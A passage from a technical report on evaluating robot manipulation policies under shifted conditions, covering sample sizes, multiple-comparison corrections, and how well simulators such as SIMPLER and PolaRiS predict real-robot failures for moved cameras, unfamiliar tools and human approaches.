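episodes. A fall from 60% to 50% requires 385. A fall from 60% to 30% requires only 40, because the required number depends on the square of the difference. With 50 episodes per condition, a test can reliably detect a fall from 90% to 68%, but will often miss a smaller one.

### Matched starting states

The formula assumes that the two conditions use unrelated starting states. If both use the same states and random seeds, the experimenter can compare them state by state. Only states where the policy succeeds in one condition and fails in the other contribute to the difference.

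Let $\psi$ be the share of states with different results and $d$ the difference between the success rates. The required number of states is then roughly

$$n = 7.85\,\frac{\psi - d^2}{d^2}.$$

For a fall from 60% to 50%, unrelated results would differ in half of the pairs, which again gives 385. With matched states, the policy might succeed only with the original camera in 15% of the states and only with the moved camera in 5%, so $\psi$ is 0.20 and 150 states are enough. The analysis has to use the pairs as well, for example with McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement, because treating matched episodes as unrelated would lose the advantage of matching.

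Matching helps less when a policy's movements are very random, since two runs from the same state then have less in common. The experimenter can estimate $\psi$ from a small trial, but should fix the number of states before the main test. Adding episodes until a difference becomes significant makes a false alarm much more likely.

### Many comparisons, many false alarms

At the 5% level, one comparison in 20 appears significant even when nothing has changed. An experimenter who compares each of 48 approach scenarios with a control should therefore expect two or three false alarms. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%.

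The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 48 comparisons, a result counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large) is below about 0.001. This roughly doubles the number of episodes required for each comparison.

Of the 15 pairs of changes in LIBERO-Plus, 12 have a p-value below 0.05 in the test that Fei and colleagues used, but only five pass the corrected threshold of 0.0033. The other ten gaps may still be real, because that test counts only successful episodes and ignores the information in the failures. In a test that also uses the failures, applied to the same published rates, 13 of the 15 pairs pass the corrected threshold.

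Making fewer comparisons is often better. An experimenter can choose a few main questions in advance, such as whether the success rate falls as the camera angle grows, and treat any other finding as a lead to follow up. If one approach direction out of eight looks unusually dangerous, testing that direction again from new starting states is a stronger check than any correction of the original p-value.

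## Do failures in the simulator predict failures on a real robot?

Running more simulated episodes makes a result more precise but doesn't show whether a real robot would fail in the same way. For moved cameras, published comparisons mostly find effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The evidence for unfamiliar tools is indirect. For human approaches, there appears to be no published comparison of how one VLA policy responds to the same approach in simulation and on a real robot.

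### What a simulator might predict

Someone who trusts a simulator may be relying on any of these claims:

- **Absolute success rate:** a policy that succeeds in 60% of simulated episodes also succeeds in about 60% of real ones.
- **Ranking of policies:** the policy that does better in the simulator also does better on the robot.
- **Ranking of shifts:** if moving the camera hurts a policy more than dimming the light in the simulator, it also does so on the robot.

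A scenario group compares one policy with itself under different conditions, so it depends mainly on whether the simulator ranks shifts in the same order as tests on a real robot. But validation studies have mostly examined whether simulators rank different policies in the right order.

They usually report two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 if the real success rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and around 0 if the two have no linear relation. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and there are $N$ policies,

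$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, |R_i - R_j| \cdot v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The table shows invented success rates, in percent, for four policies and two simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Policy B | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Policy C | 55 | 35 | 35 |
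| Policy D | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Pearson $r$** | | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| **MMRV** | | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Simulator 1 reverses only the order of B and C, which differ by 5 points on the real robot. B and C each contribute 0.05, A and D contribute nothing, and the average over the four policies is 0.025. Simulator 2 makes a much more serious mistake by ranking the best policy below both B and C.

Simulator 1 has a nearly perfect correlation even though it underestimates policy A's success rate by 30 points. Halving all its scores would leave $r$ unchanged, so a high correlation is not evidence that the absolute success rates are right.

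The correlation also depends on which policies the experimenters include. Adding one very poor policy makes a high correlation more likely, and testing only a few policies makes any estimate imprecise. With six policies, a correlation of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.99.

### SIMPLER: real policies in simulated scenes

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran policies trained on real data both on real robots and in a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. The study covered two types of robot and about 1,500 evaluation episodes. The researchers put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects instead of modelling the whole laboratory. They also copied real textures onto the objects and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until replayed commands moved it along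 the recorded path.

On one of the robots, the SIMPLER study compared six checkpoints on three kinds of task. The average correlation was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. One checkpoint came from the very start of training, which probably raised the correlation. Still, SIMPLER did far better than the common shortcut of ranking checkpoints by how closely their predicted movements match held-out demonstrations, which gave a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

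Li, Hsu and colleagues don't claim that SIMPLER reproduces absolute success rates. On the drawer tasks, simulated and real success rates differed by 13.6 points on average, even with their best visual settings.

They also tested the ranking of shifts, which matters more for stress tests. They took two checkpoints of RT-1, a predecessor of RT-2, one of them trained with artificial image changes. In the simulator and on the robot, they changed the background, the lighting, the distractor objects, the table's texture and the camera's pose. For each shift they calculated

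$$\Delta S = S_{\text{shifted}} - S_{\text{usual}},$$

where $S$ is the success rate. Camera pose and table texture had a large effect in both settings, while lighting and distractors had little. Some of the detail matched too. On the real robot, new plain table colours lowered success by 4% on average and patterned ones by 25%. The simulated figures were 2% and 24%.

The simulator also predicted a weakness that nobody had yet tested on a robot. Octo-Base, a version of Octo, was very sensitive to the colours of the simulated arm, while another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. When the team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

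This is the most direct evidence that a simulator can rank shifts correctly. It comes from two checkpoints of an old model, tested with two variations of each shift. None of the shifts involved a new tool or a person.

### Rebuilding the scene from video

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's scores no longer correlate strongly with real performance for recent general-purpose policies. SIMPLER's background is also a photograph that doesn't change when the camera moves, so it can't simulate the wrist cameras that most current VLA models use.

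PolaRiS rebuilds the scene in 3D from a video of two to five minutes. It represents surfaces as many small coloured disks, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and can draw them from new viewpoints. A mesh made from the same scan handles physical contact. A generative model turns photographs of movable objects into 3D shapes. The reconstruction typically takes less than 30 minutes on a desktop graphics card.

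In paired tests, Jain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real performance. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a benchmark that runs on real robots. Both figures compare policies with one another, so they support using the simulator to rank policies, but they are not evidence that tests in a rebuilt scene would correctly rank the difficulty of a moved camera and a longer hook.

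A rebuilt scene makes camera tests easier because the experimenter can render the same table from a new angle. Rendered images are probably less reliable from angles that the original video barely covered, so the video should include the planned test viewpoints.

Another approach replaces the physics engine with a learned video model. The model receives an image and the policy's intended movements and generates the images that would follow, which the policy then responds to. Jain and colleagues found that the open video models of 2025 did not reliably depict physical interactions, and so gave poor estimates of how well policies perform. This would be a serious problem for a tool test, because the tester would record a false success if the video model showed the hook catching a ring that it would really have missed by a centimetre.

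### When the rendered image causes the failure

A simulator can also make a policy look worse than it is. A policy trained on real images may fail only because rendered images are unfamiliar. In SIMPLER, Octo-Base succeeded in 0% of episodes with the simulated arm's original colours and 29.3% with one of the corrected versions. If someone had moved the camera in the uncorrected scene, the policy would have failed at every angle, so the test could not have measured the effect of viewpoint.

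Partial corrections don't always help. On the drawer tasks, SIMPLER's MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching and 0.050 with full matching. It rose to 0.142 when Li, Hsu and colleagues matched the background and the drawer but not the robot. They suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image disrupt the policies.

Something similar happened with AnyCamVLA, which redraws the camera image from the training viewpoint. In simulation, the method worked only after its view-synthesis network was trained on rendered images. On a real robot, Heo and colleagues used the original network, trained on real video, and π0.5 did about as well from a new viewpoint as from the usual one. Testing the original network only in simulation would have led to rejecting a method that works. The real test was easier in one respect, because both input images came from scene cameras and the network didn't have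 to redraw a wrist view.

Jain and colleagues briefly fine-tune the policy on simulated demonstrations to accustom it to rendered images. The demonstrations come from other scenes and tasks, so the policy isn't trained on the test itself. But the policy being stress-tested is then no longer exactly the one the robot will use. If the extra demonstrations showed several camera positions, they might also make the policy more tolerant of a moved camera, so it would be safer to record them all from the usual viewpoint.

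Testing the model under the same ordinary conditions on the real robot and in the simulator provides two baselines, which separate a rendering problem from the effect of the shift under test. The table gives invented results for 50 episodes in each condition.

| Real, usual | Simulated, usual | Simulated, shifted | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 44 | 12 | The shift causes most of the simulated failures |
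| 45 | 15 | 4 | The simulator itself causes many failures, so the effect of the shift is unclear |
| 15 | 14 | 4 | The policy has not learned the task well enough for a stress test |
| 45 | 44 | 43 | The shift appears harmless, at least in the simulator |

A low simulated baseline can come from inaccurate arm control or contact physics as well as from the images. One way to tell is to replay the commands from a successful real episode in the simulator. If the replay also succeeds, the control and physics are probably good enough, and the images are the most likely cause.

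Even the first row isn't conclusive. The policy may barely tolerate rendered images and fail when the viewpoint also changes, even though it could handle that viewpoint in real images. A small test of the shifted condition on the real robot can check for this by giving a real $\Delta S$ to compare with the simulated one. Twenty real episodes in each condition are enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 50%, but too few to measure the size of the fall precisely.

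This real test should include some shifts that looked harmless in the simulator, as in the last row. Testing only the shifts that caused failures in the simulator would miss any that cause failures only on the robot, and missing a real failure is more dangerous than a false alarm.

Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO don't have this rendering problem, because they learned from rendered images. But nobody will run them on a real robot, so their failures predict real ones only if a policy trained on real demonstrations has the same weakness.

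### Cameras: the same direction, a different size

Three of the camera studies allow a numerical comparison between simulation and real robots. Each trained one set of policies in simulation and another on real demonstrations, then moved the camera in both settings. The table shows how many percentage points the ordinary policy lost when the camera moved, and how many points higher the proposed method scored than the ordinary policy with the camera moved.

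| Study | Loss, simulated | Loss, real | Gain, simulated | Gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVLA (π0) | 59.0 | 47.3 | 18.2 | 13.3 |
| *Cross-View* (π0.5) | 13.8 | 35.6 | 7.4 | 21.1 |
| G³VLA (π0), test tube | 5.5 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| G³VLA (π0), pouring nuts | 5.5 | 25.0 | 6.4 | 12.5 |

(The two G³VLA rows share one simulated experiment. The real pouring score gives half credit for finishing the first of two stages.)

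Moving the camera lowered success in all four rows. In three of them, success fell more than twice as much in reality as in simulation. The tasks, cameras and training views also differed between the two, so this gap doesn't measure the simulator's error.

Li, Jiang and colleagues ran the largest test on real robots, with 300 episodes per average. π0 succeeded 63.3% of the time with the camera unmoved, and its success rate fell to 53.3%, 39.3% and 16.0% when the camera was turned around the robot's base by 5, 10 and 15 degrees. GR00T N1.7's success rate fell similarly, from 64.7% to 14.7%. The simulated π0 in the table lost even more at 15 degrees, but it was trained on one viewpoint, while the real policies were trained on five.

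In simulation, CamVLA already outperformed π0 from familiar viewpoints. The same was true on the real robot, where its advantage was 15.7 points from the usual viewpoint and 13.3 points after a 15-degree turn.

The *Cross-View* experiment shows how a simulator can get the details wrong. Its consistency term raised real success from new viewpoints from 48 to 67 episodes out of 90. From the familiar viewpoints it made no difference (80 without it and 79 with it). So far this agrees with the simulation. But in the simulated test with a restricted range of training views, the term did harm at a higher camera elevation. On the real robot, the higher and more top-down viewpoint was where it helped most:

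| New real viewpoint | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Further away | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Turned around the table | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Higher and more top-down | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The two elevation tests are not equivalent, because the simulated one went beyond the trained elevation, while the real one placed the camera between two training cameras but higher. Still, a team relying on the simulated result would have expected the method to fail in the real elevation test, where it turned out to be most useful.

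The real-robot trials of G³VLA are too few to show how large the effect is. Peng and colleagues ran four trials from each viewpoint, so each score for new viewpoints comes from 12 trials. The 58.3% for the test-tube task is 7 successes out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate from 32% to 81%. Plain π0.5 did slightly better on that task from new viewpoints (41.7%) than from familiar ones (37.5%), presumably by chance.

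The policies often failed in similar ways in simulation and on real robots. When Heo and colleagues moved the camera on their real robot, π0.5 brought its hand close to the object but missed the grasp. This is what would happen if the policy still acted as if the camera were roughly in its old position, as the simulated experiments suggest.

A proper test would run the same policy in simulation and on a real robot. The experimenter would train the policy on real demonstrations, recreate the laboratory in simulation, and turn the real and simulated cameras by the same angles. Li, Hsu and colleagues came close to this, but they used policies that predate the VLA models in the table.

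### Tools: reliable geometry, uncertain contact

A simulator reproduces the geometry of a hook exactly, so a policy that repeats an old wrist path will miss by the same distance in the simulator and on the real table. The results are less certain to match once the tip touches the ring, because they then depend on quantities that designers often estimate.

SIMPLER is typical. Li, Hsu and colleagues gave most objects a uniform density, which they looked up or asked GPT-4 for, based friction on the material's usual properties, and built collision shapes from convex pieces. They also chose tasks with mostly rigid objects, whose movements simulators approximate fairly well. Their strong correlations may therefore not hold for a blade that cuts through sand or a ring that may slide off a bent hook.

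Accurate simulation of arm control matters more when the robot holds a tool. When Li, Hsu and colleagues copied the real controller's stiffness and damping values into the simulator, the simulated arm strayed from the recorded path and missed a drinks can. A long tool magnifies small errors in the wrist's orientation. An error of 2 degrees moves the tip of a 14 cm hook by 0.5 cm and the tip of a 26 cm hook by 0.9 cm. If the ring tolerates an error of 1.5 cm, the longer hook's error takes up more than half of that margin. A simulator with slightly wrong arm control could therefore make long tools look harder, or easier, to use than they are.

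The evidence that failures in simulation predict failures on a real robot is encouraging but indirect. Goel and colleagues found two plug shapes by searching in simulation, and both also gave a real robot trouble. Testing each tool in simulation raised A²-VLA's success on a real robot. Neither study compared a VLA policy's failures in simulation with its failures on a real robot using the same unseen tools.

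Such a comparison would be cheap for the hook group, because a 3D printer can make real copies of the simulated hooks from the same files. A 14 cm source hook, the 18 cm hook and the 26 cm hook would be enough to start with. The experimenter would record where the tip first comes down and whether the block crosses the line. If the tip lands in the same place in simulation and on the real robot, but only the real ring slips off, the simulator has predicted the aiming error correctly but not the friction.

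### People: what can be tested without risk

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't fully capture contact dynamics, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. More realistic graphics would not solve any of these problems. Even a simulated person who reacts to the robot would not be enough, because the person and the robot respond to each other's movements, so a small error in the simulated person's reactions can lead to a different encounter.

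Each of the following methods checks part of a human scenario without putting anybody within the robot's reach.

A dummy arm on a motorised rail allows the closest comparison between simulation and reality, because the same script can drive both the dummy and the simulated human arm. The experimenter can compare the robot's reaction time, minimum separation and collision rate, and a force sensor inside the dummy can measure the impact. The test also includes the real delays of the cameras, computer and robot, which a simulation can only estimate. The dummy should have a sleeve and a realistic hand, since the policy may respond to how an arm looks. The dummy can't show how a person would react.

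Recorded motion makes the simulated human paths more realistic. A motion-capture system records people's arms and shoulders as they reach across the table with the robot switched off, and the simulator replays the recordings next to a working robot. The speeds, pauses and postures come from real people, but the recordings don't show how people move beside a working robot.

**A person in virtual reality** can react to the robot. The participant stands in an empty room, sees the simulated robot through a headset, reaches into its workspace with a tracked hand, and can pull back if it swerves. Only this method, of the three, can reveal the corridor problem, in which the person and the robot dodge the same way. But people who know that the robot can't hurt them may act more boldly than they would beside a real one, and headset delay would change their timing.

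Virtual reality can also improve the scripts. If most participants pull back when the gripper comes within 20 cm, the experimenter can give the scripted human arm that rule and check whether it produces about as many collisions as the participants did. The rule would still describe people facing a simulated robot, so experimenters could also let participants reach towards a slow, light robot arm behind a transparent screen and check whether they pull back at the same distance.
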